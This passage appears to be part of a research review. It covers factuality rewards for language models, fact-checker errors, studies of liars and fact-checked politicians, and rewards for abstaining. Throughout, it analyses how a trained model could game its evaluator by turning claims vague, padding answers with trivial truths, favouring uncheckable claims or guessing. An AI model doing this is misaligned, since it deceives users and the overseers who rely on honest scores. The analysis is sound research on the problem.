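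Song and colleagues asked three annotators to judge 320 claims against the search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted nine and left 135 undecided. VeriScore labels both of the last two groups unsupported, so the search results contradicted only 6% of the claims in that category. The researchers also tried a prompt with three possible verdicts, but the language models performed worse with it. VeriScore therefore cannot abstain from a verdict on a claim it has extracted.

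FActScore can penalise a fact because Wikipedia doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 statements that annotators had marked as not supported, all from PerplexityAI, a system with a search engine. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven had no support on a page that should have mentioned them if they were true. Five were subjective, including a journalist's praise for an actor, which the system had copied from Wikipedia without marking it as a quotation.

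ChatGPT's FActScore also fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Much of this drop is probably due to real errors, but pages about obscure people may be too short to confirm many true facts.

VeriScore's filter removes most text that makes no factual claims. VeriScore extracted an average of 0.03 claims per sentence from creative stories, compared with 2.08 from biographies. Annotators preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. However, the test left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, and the check might have removed some of the claims annotators disliked.

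Automated fact-checkers still check some vague claims. VeriScore extracted the claim that Germany "is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing global landscape" and marked it unsupported. It also extracted a claim about a "systematic review" published in 2019, although the claim didn't identify the review. A model that wrote vaguely to avoid the checker would therefore sometimes lose reward.

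### What the reward favours

The reward that Chen and colleagues designed is

*R* = *S*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *S*) + *μW*.

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second term rewards detail. In the third, *W* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format receives a reward of −1 instead.

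Suppose an answer has ten extracted claims and the search supports eight. The table shows how several changes would affect the first term and F1@K for *K* = 10. It describes an incentive, not an observed result of training.

| Change to the answer | *S* | *T* | *S*/(*T* + 1) | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Correct the two failed claims | 10 | 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Delete them | 8 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
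| Make them too vague to extract | 8 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Replace them with obscure claims that the search can't confirm | 8 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Keep them and add ten trivial truths | 18 | 20 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Correcting the failed claims raises the first term by only 0.02 more than making them vague does. Deleting them works as well as making them vague, but a vague sentence can make the answer seem more complete, which might help it win the comparison in the third term.

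The reward gives no advantage to obscure claims. If the search has a probability *q* of supporting an added claim, the expected first term becomes (*S* + *q*)/(*T* + 2), which is higher than before only if *q* exceeds *S*/(*T* + 1). For the original answer, the search would need at least a 73% chance of supporting the new claim. Adding an obscure fact that is certainly true but that the search has only a 40% chance of supporting would lower the expected score.

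The other terms only partly change these incentives. With *μ* = 0.1, the value in the main experiment, losing the comparison lowers the reward by 0.10, which is less than the gain from vagueness (0.16) or trivial truths (0.13). The main experiment had no detail term. With *λ* = 0.1, the largest value tested, the answer padded with trivial truths would score higher than the vague one on the first two terms together (1.15 against 1.11).

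### Shorter answers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured the effects of a reward that penalises unsupported statements but not omissions. A language model labelled each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing factual support. The reward was 1 if the answer had no unsupported or contradictory sentences and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, even a mostly accurate model gets a higher average reward by writing fewer factual sentences. If each factual sentence independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with ten of them passes 60% of the time and one with five passes 77% of the time.

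The researchers also measured coverage, using a checklist for each question. Two language models drafted the points that a good answer should include, and a third merged their lists. Required points account for 80% of the coverage score, and optional points count only if the answer covers all the required ones.

Training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with this reward raised its share of fully grounded answers from 0.214 to 0.412, but lowered coverage from 0.459 to 0.334 and the average number of factual sentences from 16.0 to 11.7. These are averages over four tests, which differ considerably. The figures below average the ratings of the two language models that judged the answers.

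| Test of Qwen3-4B | Fully grounded answers | Coverage | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 0.44 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.43 | 9.5 → 4.6 |
| General questions | 0.17 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.27 | 23.1 → 20.1 |
| Biographies with reference text | 0.15 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 15.9 → 14.2 |
| Biographies from memory | 0.10 → 0.01 | 0.39 → 0.04 | 15.4 → 8.1 |

About 70% of the fall in average coverage comes from the biographies written from memory. But a model trained to maximise coverage alone also scored only about 0.05 on them, so the penalty for unsupported sentences is unlikely to be the main cause. Without the biographies, average coverage falls only from 0.48 to 0.43. The clearest evidence of the expected trade-off comes from the questions about a supplied document, where the model wrote half as many factual sentences and made fewer errors but left out more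 of what the question required.

The same reward had a stronger effect on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Grounding rose from 0.206 to about 0.5, and coverage fell from 0.364 to either 0.163 or 0.223. It is unclear which, because the paper's summary and detailed results appear to swap this reward with another one. In early runs, the model's answers became so short within a few steps that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

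Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by including coverage in the reward, with weights of 0.5 for grounding, 0.4 for coverage and 0.1 for a comparison with a reference answer. With these weights, Qwen3-4B reached 0.273 on grounding and 0.499 on coverage, both above their starting values. Rewarding only coverage raised coverage to 0.546, but grounding fell to 0.097.

Answers don't always get shorter. When Chen and colleagues compared rewards, training on the first term alone raised the average number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. The 1 in that term's denominator may have helped, because with it an answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.50, while an answer with 50 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.98.

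### True statements beside the question

Chen and colleagues also observed the second kind of change, toward irrelevant facts. When they trained a model on the first term and a small reward for detail (*λ* = 0.01), precision rose from 45.0% to 74.5% and the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 38.3. But a language model preferred the new answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. The researchers found that the trained model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. They did not count these statements, so the preference rate is an indirect measure of how common they were. When they trained on the first and third terms instead, precision was 68.1% and the preference rate was 54.4%.

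In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) counted irrelevant facts. They retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five methods for improving factuality, including Chen and colleagues' method and KnowRL, which also rewards the model for declining to answer. A language model then judged whether each supported claim was relevant to the question.

In one example from a run without the third term, the model could not identify the garden designer Diego Suarez. It then explained what garden designers do and named several famous ones. The first term of its reward was 0.93. After training with the full reward, 36% of the biographies still contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim, and biographies with more of these claims earned higher rewards on average.

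But the 36% doesn't show that training made the model add such claims, because the other methods that produced full-length answers had similar or higher rates, up to 46%. The average numbers of claims also allow a comparison with the model before training.

| Irrelevant share of supported claims | Before training | After Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 12% | 11% |
| General factual questions | 20% | 25% |

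The share hardly changed for biographies and rose slightly for general questions. Both figures are probably too high, because when the language model judged a claim irrelevant, human annotators agreed only 55% of the time.

None of the five methods clearly outperformed the original model overall. One method, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies, but its biographies were about three words long. Chen and colleagues' method improved F1@K on biographies by 0.017 once irrelevant claims were removed, but this gain was no longer statistically significant when the researchers changed *K* from 20 to 23.

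In reproducing Chen and colleagues' method, Amatya and colleagues ran only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. In the original evaluation setup, precision on biographies rose by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 21.2 in the original study. Both this small gain and the trained model's tendency to produce irrelevant facts are therefore weak evidence of what longer training would do.

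### Whether the prose became vaguer

None of these studies directly measured drift toward vague or otherwise uncheckable prose. Wang and colleagues let their judge label sentences as needing no factual support, but they don't report whether those sentences became more common. The number of factual sentences would fall whether the model deleted them or turned them into vague ones that received this label.

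The same ambiguity affects Chen and colleagues' results. With their main reward, the average number of unsupported claims per answer fell from 22.1 to 10.8, while supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0. The model may have corrected unsupported claims, left them out or made them too vague to extract. The researchers checked claims with different language models in training and in the final evaluation, which protects against some quirks of a particular checker. But both checks covered only verifiable claims, so both could miss vague prose.

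Claims per sentence would be more informative, because it should fall if a model writes more sentences with nothing checkable in them. Chen and colleagues first train the model to imitate answers that VeriScore rated as the most precise. Figures from Amatya and colleagues imply that this stage hardly changed the number of claims per sentence in biographies (2.03 before and 2.01 after) and raised it from 1.33 to 1.72 on general factual questions. So choosing answers by their precision did not make the prose vaguer by this measure. The sentence counts cover only this first stage, not the reinforcement learning that followed.

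*FactAlign* (2024) trains models on whole answers and single sentences labelled with SAFE's procedure. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with this method, its answers shortened from 705 words to 593, but the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. Like the previous result, this is evidence against a drift toward vagueness, but it is weaker because SAFE extracts vague statements as well as specific ones. The model also repeated itself less after training, which may have affected the count.

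### Reward models that can't search

An evaluator that can't look anything up may favour obscure claims more directly. Before automated checking was fast enough to use during training, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used FActScore to label a set of answers and trained reward models on the labels. Each answer gained 2 points for every correct fact and lost 3 for every incorrect one.

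Their standard reward model was trained on answers by GPT-3.5. Some of these contained true facts that the reward model, based on the smaller Llama 2, couldn't recognise. It therefore learnt to give high scores to some answers it couldn't judge, and it greatly overrated answers about unfamiliar subjects. A second, "conservative" reward model was trained on Llama 2's own answers. These were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so it learnt to give such answers low scores.

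| Share of facts that were true | Biographies | Plots of films and books |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47% | 45% |
| After training with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| After training with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two rewards produced models that stated similar numbers of true facts, but the model trained with the conservative reward stated far fewer false ones. On obscure subjects, it tended to give less informative answers. For example, its summary of *Sam and Friends* said only that it was a series of short films with puppets, and the "short films" part was wrong.

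The results don't show drift. Even with the standard reward model, the share of true facts rose above its starting level, so the inflated scores weakened the training but did not reverse its effect. The questions also fixed the subject of each answer, and Kang and colleagues did not measure whether the model chose more obscure details about it.

Language models used as judges can overrate claims in the same way if they have no evidence to consult. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether claims in biographies written by InstructGPT were true. Without retrieved text, its answers implied a FActScore of 82%, compared with 42.5% from human annotators. With passages from Wikipedia, its estimate was 48%. This weakness may also have affected training by Wang and colleagues, because half of their training questions came without a document and the judge could use its own knowledge.

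### Errors by the fact-checkers

In an audit by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore, a fact-checker that can search, was more likely to reject supported claims than to accept unsupported ones. Two of the researchers independently judged 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They used the same kind of search results it used and counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence didn't settle it. Where the two researchers agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

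These rates imply that VeriScore caught more than nine in ten of the claims that both researchers considered unsupported. But the researchers judged whether the search results supported a claim, not whether it was true, so a false claim that several websites repeat could pass both their check and VeriScore's. In training, roughly one in three rejections would penalise a model for a claim that the available evidence supports.

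The audit also revealed problems with extraction. The two researchers agreed that 24 of the 300 items weren't claims. In one biography of a singer, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles and marked them as supported. When the researchers ran the scoring twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Judges can also disagree about the direction of a change. For Qwen3-4B's biographies with reference text, coverage with the grounding-only reward fell from 0.82 to 0.68 according to one of Wang and colleagues' judges, but rose from 0.36 to 0.53 according to the other.

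The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of training method. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies using only each subject's Wikipedia article instead of a web search, the original model's precision fell from 35% to 14%. The articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. *FactAlign* reports much less sensitivity to the source of evidence. Replacing SAFE's web search with a Wikipedia search gave counts of supported and unsupported claims that correlated with the original counts at 0.93 and 0.82. The two results are compatible because a search of all of Wikipedia finds more evidence than a single article contains, and counts can correlate closely even if one checker consistently finds less support than the other.

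## Observations of released models and of people whose statements are checked

In most experiments so far, researchers trained a model themselves and could compare it with its earlier state. Outsiders usually see a released model only after training. They can count its uncheckable claims, but they can't easily tell whether training on truth ratings produced them. Studies of people avoid this problem because researchers can observe how someone's statements change after a warning or a published correction, but people and language models learn differently.

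### An encyclopedia written from memory

For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three language models write encyclopedia articles without a search engine or other sources. Each model began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, took its next subjects from the links in that article, and continued in the same way. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B wrote about 120,000 each. The models therefore chose most of their own subjects, whereas an ordinary test covers only what its designers thought to ask about.

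Another language model then extracted up to ten claims from each sampled article and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. It labelled each claim supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence. Wikipedia covered the subjects of 567 articles in a random sample of 1,000 by GPT-5-mini. Of the claims in those 567 articles, 68.4% were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% lacked sufficient evidence. The share lacking sufficient evidence grew with the number of links between the subject and Vannevar Bush.

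| Links from the first article | Subjects sampled | Subjects on Wikipedia | Claims supported | Claims refuted | Claims unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 200 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 200 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 200 | 56% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 200 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

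Distance from Bush is only a rough measure of obscurity. Articles on the subjects of the 1,000 most-edited English Wikipedia pages, which have attracted much attention, provide a more direct contrast. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of the claims in these articles and left 13.3% unsettled, less than half the unsettled share in the random sample.

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not assert more falsehoods about remote subjects, and that the evaluation instead fails to capture what the model knows. Their figures don't establish this. Wikipedia can refute a claim only if it covers the same point, so the refuted share may stay low because Wikipedia covers remote subjects in less detail. Even if every verdict in the last row is right, between 56% and 99% of the claims could be true. If half of the unsettled claims were false, the model's error rate would be 22.5% rather than 1%.

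A second source of evidence was no more conclusive. For each subject, the researchers collected up to three pages from 133 vetted websites, including those of governments, news agencies and academic publishers. They found usable pages for 311 of the 433 sampled subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. These pages supported 57.6% of the claims, refuted 0.6% and left 41.8% unsettled.

The choice of evidence also changed the results for well-known subjects. Checking claims about the most-edited subjects against Wikipedia left 13.3% unsettled, while checking the same articles against the vetted websites left 23.0% unsettled. The unsettled share therefore depends on the evidence as well as the model.

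The automated verdicts contain errors, as do those of the fact-checkers in the previous section. One person reviewed 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts, 33 each of supported, unsettled and refuted, and judged 37 of the claims supported, 38 unsettled and 24 refuted. The large unsettled shares are therefore more trustworthy than small differences between refuted shares.

### Generalities and predictions

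*LLMpedia* offers little evidence about vague generalities or predictions. Its instructions for extracting claims exclude opinions, hedged statements and hypotheticals, so most vague generalities and predictions are never counted. GPT-5-mini's articles average about 885 words, but at most ten claims from each article count toward the scores. A model could therefore turn half of its sentences into praise or speculation without changing its scores, as long as ten equally accurate factual claims remained.

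Liang and colleagues' counts of weasel words are the closest figures on generalities, but they include a before-and-after comparison only for small assistants. The training experiments described so far did not count predictions separately, so they do not show whether training makes a model offer more predictions.

Everyday conversations would be poor evidence of a drift toward uncheckable claims, because users often ask questions that call for a prediction, such as whether house prices will fall or who will win an election. If a newer model makes more predictions than an older one, its users may be asking different questions. A better comparison would give both models the same questions and count the predictions users requested separately from those they didn't.

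A study of this drift would also record when each prediction comes due. A rater scoring answers today can't check a forecast for next Tuesday or one for 2040, although the first will soon be easy to check. Tests of forecasting accuracy usually wait for the outcome, so they can show whether a model predicts well, but not whether training taught it to make predictions where it once stated facts.

### Why a snapshot cannot establish drift

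Fewer documents cover obscure subjects, so a model has less to learn from and an evaluator has less to check its claims against. This alone could produce the pattern in the table, even in a model trained only to imitate text, without truth ratings. It could also explain why ChatGPT's FActScore falls steeply for little-known people.

Comparing released models doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. On 1,000 subjects that all three models had written about, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of the claims by GPT-5-mini, 85.8% of those by DeepSeek-V3 and 79.1% of those by Llama-3.3-70B. Wikipedia covers about 940 of these subjects. The choice of subject can't explain the differences, but the models also differ in size and training text. The comparison between *LLMpedia* and Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, is even harder to interpret. On the most-edited subjects, Wikipedia left 19.1% of Grokipedia's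 claims unsettled, compared with 13.3% for *LLMpedia*. But Grokipedia's articles are more than three times as long, and xAI has not disclosed how it produces them.

The share of unsettled claims can change without any training. In a trial with 500 articles per setting, Saeed and Razniewski asked GPT-5-mini to write a sheet of facts about each subject before writing the article, which reduced the unsettled share from 6.0% to 3.4%. When they instead let the model reason a little longer without the fact sheet, the supported share fell from 89.5% to 84.6%, which they attribute to extra speculative detail. Two released systems could differ by this much because of their default settings.

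A more informative study would apply the before-and-after test described earlier to one model, just before and after reinforcement learning with truth ratings. Both versions should already follow instructions, since a model that can't yet write an article on request would differ for reasons unrelated to the ratings. Both would get the same list of well-known and obscure subjects, with the same outline and length for each article. If each version chose subjects by following its own links, their articles would be hard to compare, because the subjects might rarely match. The three models in *LLMpedia* had only 7.3% of their combined subjects in common.

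The count would also have to include the hedged sentences and predictions that *LLMpedia* leaves out. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since generating the articles for *LLMpedia* cost about $3,500. But researchers would need the developer to supply the earlier version and describe the reward.

### Liars who expect a check

Psychologists have tested a related idea about people, known as the verifiability approach to lie detection. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* explains the dilemma behind it. Liars want to provide many details because they believe detailed stories sound honest, but an investigator may check those details and expose them. They could avoid this risk by adding details that nobody can check.

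This reasoning suggests that liars will give fewer checkable details than honest people and more uncheckable ones. Experiments support the first prediction, but there is little evidence for the second, which would be closer to replacing checkable details with uncheckable ones.

In an influential 2014 experiment by Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, some participants stole an exam on a university campus while others went about their normal business. Everyone then wrote a statement claiming to have done nothing unusual. Among participants who knew that an interviewer would look for checkable details, honest people gave 17.9 on average and liars gave 7.0, a difference (*d*) of 1.14 standard deviations.

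Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, repeated this version in a preregistered study of 72 people in Amsterdam. They randomly assigned 34 participants to steal and copy an exam and 38 to spend 15 minutes on ordinary activities. They told everyone that the interviewer would check their statement, and offered those who seemed innocent a chance to win €35. Two coders who did not know who was lying counted the details. A detail was checkable if an identifiable person had taken part in or witnessed the activity, or if a document or recording might confirm it.

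| Average number of details | Honest participants | Liars | Size of the difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.50 |
| Uncheckable | 17.6 | 13.8 | 0.38 |
| All | 24.8 | 17.6 | 0.80 |

Honest participants gave more details of both kinds, although chance could explain the difference in uncheckable ones. Based on these averages, uncheckable details made up 79% of the liars' details and 71% of the honest participants'. Drift would also raise this share, but the liars' share was higher because they left details out, not because they replaced checkable details with additional uncheckable ones.

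The difference in checkable details (*d* = 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.98) was less than half as large as in the original experiment. With a difference of this size, a randomly chosen honest participant has about a 64% chance of giving more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar. In both experiments, counting all details separated honest participants from liars better than counting only checkable ones, so Verschuere and colleagues questioned whether sorting details by checkability adds anything. Only 46% of participants thought a check was likely, so the warning may have had less effect than it would in a real investigation.

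Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found similar differences between liars and honest people in checkable details. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) combined 28 comparisons and found a difference of 0.49, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.74. *The verifiability approach* (2021) combined 20 comparisons with 1,532 people and found a difference of 0.42. Neither found that liars reliably gave more uncheckable details than honest people.

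It is less clear how firmly the evidence rules out the idea that liars give more uncheckable details. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, write that the research has falsified it. "Unproven" would be a better description, because the larger meta-analysis reports a Bayes factor of 1.12 for this comparison, so its data fit a difference and no difference almost equally well. The replication offers stronger evidence against the idea, since its data were about ten times more likely if liars did not give more uncheckable details than if they did.

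Nahari has since suggested to Verschuere and colleagues that the theory requires only that liars give more uncheckable details than checkable ones. The liars in the replication did so, but so did the honest participants. The replicators think this is probably because the coding rules are stricter about calling a detail checkable.

Brennen and Magnussen also question the better-supported result on checkable details. Most of the experiments were too small, the inventors of the approach co-wrote many of the studies with the largest effects, and nobody had yet demonstrated the method in the field.

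### What a warning adds

To learn how liars react to the prospect of a check, researchers need to warn some liars and not others, rather than only compare liars with honest people. Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026), in *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, did this with 410 people in an online survey. Half said that they had had COVID-19, and the other half pretended. Everyone wrote an email asking a doctor for a sick-leave certificate, with information about symptoms, medicines and contacts. The researchers randomly chose about half of each group and warned them that someone might verify the details.

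The table gives the average numbers of details. The uncheckable figures come from subtracting the checkable details from the total.

| Group | Checkable, no warning → warning | Uncheckable, no warning → warning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4.7 → 11.0 | 14.4 → 14.4 |
| Pretending | 2.4 → 2.3 | 6.7 → 12.6 |

The warning led honest people to add checkable details. Liars added almost as many details, but nearly all were uncheckable, so the uncheckable share of their details rose from about 74% to 84%. This study is the closest parallel to drift among the studies of lying discussed here, because it compares similar liars under different expectations. However, the liars mostly added uncheckable details without replacing checkable ones, whose number hardly fell.

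The result needs replication before it can be relied on heavily. The researchers did not verify any of the details, so those classed as "checkable" may be false. Ribatti and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which warned malingerers wrote longer statements by inventing details that an investigator could have checked, so a warning evidently doesn't always lead liars to choose falsehoods that are harder to check.

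### Politicians after a fact-check

*Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026) followed 55 Italian members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021, whereas participants in laboratory studies of lying write only one statement. The researchers collected all the politicians' public statements from the main news agencies. Each week for ten weeks, a program picked out statements that made verifiable claims, and Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation, identified the incorrect ones. The researchers then randomly chose one politician who had made an incorrect statement that week, and one of that politician's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published its verdict the following Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter.

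The researchers compared changes over time in the statements of ten politicians who received a fact-check and 45 who did not. The table gives their estimates, except for the last row, which comes from subtracting verifiable statements from all statements.

| Statements per week | Average before the intervention, politicians later fact-checked | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
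| Incorrect | 0.67 | −0.38 | 0.15 |
| Correct | 1.07 | −0.04 | 0.29 |
| All verifiable | 1.73 | −0.42 | 0.39 |
| All statements | 52.17 | −6.53 | 3.36 |
| Unverifiable | 50.44 | −6.11 | Not reported |

The fact-checked politicians' incorrect statements fell by more than half of their earlier average, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, because the researchers selected politicians who had just made an incorrect statement, and an unusually bad week is usually followed by a more ordinary one. They therefore compared these politicians with others who had also made an incorrect statement but were not selected. The estimated fall was then 0.27 incorrect statements a week, which was smaller but still statistically significant.

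It is less certain that the politicians became vaguer. Mattozzi and colleagues report that the proportion of unverifiable statements rose and conclude that politicians tended to replace incorrect statements with silence or with unverifiable ones. But the averages in the table imply that the number of unverifiable statements fell by about six a week. Their share of all statements rose only from 96.7% to 97.1%, because the number of verifiable statements fell by a larger percentage. The politicians seem mainly to have said less, rather than to have substituted unverifiable statements for incorrect ones.

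The evidence for a retreat from verifiable statements is also weak. The share of weeks in which a politician made any verifiable statement fell by an estimated 15 percentage points, but this drop is not significant even at the 10% level. An earlier version of *Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2022) reported the drop without that qualification. The finding that correct statements did not change is also imprecise, because the standard error is large enough that they could have fallen or risen by about half.

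Because of this imprecision, it is unclear whether the politicians became more careful with facts or avoided statements that a fact-checker could attack. Mattozzi and colleagues doubt that the politicians were merely correcting honest mistakes, partly because those with another negative fact-check in the previous year responded at least as strongly. However, only two of the ten fact-checked politicians were in that group. The researchers found similar results in a pilot study and an observational study, which brought the total to 20 fact-checked politicians. These results make the fall in incorrect statements more credible, but they don't establish the politicians' motive.

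### Foreseeing a check and learning from a reward

These people could all foresee a check. The participants in the exam experiment heard about it before they wrote their statements, and the politicians could read which claim had failed and why. A person can work out from a single warning that a vague remark is safer than a precise one, without having tried it, whereas GRPO can reinforce only answers the model has already produced. A model that had learnt to predict its evaluator's verdicts might behave more like someone who expects a check, but the human studies can't show that training produces one.

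The difference between people and models doesn't always make drift less likely in models. Each politician received one fact-check during the study, whereas reinforcement learning scores many answers, so training can reinforce an advantage too small for a person to notice. The model also needn't intend to deceive anyone. Participants in the lying experiments knew their stories were false, but a model may be wrong about an obscure subject and keep making the same errors because nobody catches them.

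People were also free to say less. The liars in Amsterdam gave fewer details than honest participants, and the politicians made fewer statements after a fact-check. A model can do the same only if its reward allows shorter answers or "I don't know". If the reward requires a full answer to every question, the model cannot say less, and the human studies give little indication of what it will write.

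## Rewards for abstaining

A model can say less by abstaining, or declining to answer or to assert a claim, usually with "I don't know". Whether it learns to do this in training depends largely on how the reward for "I don't know" compares with the reward for a wrong answer.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading language models rewards guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. The researchers prove that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. In 2026 *Nature* published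 a peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The same incentive arises when a developer uses such grades as a reward. If half of the answers in a GRPO group are guesses with a 10% chance of being right and half are "I don't know", the group's average reward is 0.05. The guesses have an average advantage of 0.05, although nine in ten are wrong.

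This argument applies even when every claim can be checked. The grader in it catches every error, and the model still guesses because a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention. But models often guess about obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's original training text appear there only once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. An evaluator is also likely to have trouble finding a fact that appears in so few places.

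### A penalty that sets the threshold

Their remedy is to make errors cost more than abstaining. The scoring is the same as in the arithmetic experiment described earlier, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*λ* for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right expects *p* − *λ*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *λ*. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, the grader therefore sets *λ* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

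Kalai and colleagues also want each question's instructions to state the threshold. One model can then do best under every penalty, by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. When the threshold is hidden, a model that abstains often does better under one penalty and a model that rarely abstains does better under another. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

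### When the evaluator misses errors

The formula assumes that the grader recognises every wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues note that several of the tests they examined use language models as graders, which may mark some wrong answers as correct. They do not adjust the penalty for this, but the adjustment is easy to derive.

Suppose the evaluator catches a wrong answer with probability *d* and otherwise rewards it as if it were right. The expected reward for answering is

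*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) − *λ*(1 − *p*)*d* = 1 − (1 + *λ*)(1 − *p*)*d*.

Setting this to zero at *p* = *t* gives the penalty needed to keep the threshold at *t*:

*λ* = (1 − (1 − *t*)*d*)/((1 − *t*)*d*).

With *d* = 1 this reduces to *t*/(1 − *t*). The table gives the results for a threshold of 75%.

| Share of errors caught | Penalty needed | If the penalty stays at 3, answering pays above |
|---|---|---|
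| 100% | 3 | 75% confidence |
| 90% | 3.4 | 72% confidence |
| 50% | 7 | 50% confidence |
| 25% | 15 | 0% confidence |
| 10% | 39 | No minimum |

If the evaluator catches one error in ten and the penalty stays at 3, answering has an expected reward of 0.72 for a model that is 30% confident. Even an answer that is certainly wrong has an expected reward of 0.60, so answering always has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know".

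Raising the penalty to 39 for every question would overcorrect. Where the evaluator catches 90% of errors, the model would have to be more than 97% confident before answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining. If the model had to write something, the harsher penalty would also strengthen the incentive to choose obscure claims, as in the earlier illustration. To set the right threshold for each kind of question, the developer would need to know what share of errors the evaluator misses on each and adjust the penalty to match.

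If an evaluator can tell when it has failed to settle an answer, a simpler option is to give that answer a reward of 0, the same as "I don't know". If it settles the same share *s* of right and wrong answers, the expected reward for answering becomes *s*(*p* − *λ*(1 − *p*)). This is positive above the same threshold as before for any *s* above 0, but a smaller *s* weakens the incentive. At *s* = 0.1, the model with 30% confidence expects to lose only 0.18 by answering, instead of 1.8. The rule also doesn't help with errors that the evaluator mistakenly confirms as true.

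### Paying for "I don't know"

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models with a reward of 2 for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They also added 1 for correct formatting or subtracted 1 for incorrect formatting, and added up to 1 more depending on the share of factual statements in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supported. Counting only the reward for the answer, attempting a question earns 3*p* − 1 on average, where *p* is the chance of being right, so declining earns more when *p* is below two thirds.

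The table shows results for one of the models on 300 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. The last column was calculated by subtraction.

| Training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Wrong | Declined | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 20.3% | 1.7% |
| Full reward | 57.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
| Without the reward for supported reasoning | 60.7% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| Declining earns −1, the same as an error | 78.7% | 20.3% | 1.0% |

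The model got five questions right before training and five afterwards. All of the improvement came from declining more often, which was sensible for a model that got about 2% of its attempts right. Ren and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to checking the reasoning, but the third row suggests that most of the change on this test came from scoring the answer.

The run in the last row is close to a direct test of the argument about guessing, because a guess can't score lower than a refusal. Training no longer reduced errors. On a Chinese counterpart of the test, refusals fell from 25.7% to 8.7% and errors rose from 68.3% to 84.3%. Refusals rose early in this run before falling. Ren and colleagues attribute the early rise to the penalty for errors, but refusals carried the same penalty, so it can't be the whole explanation.

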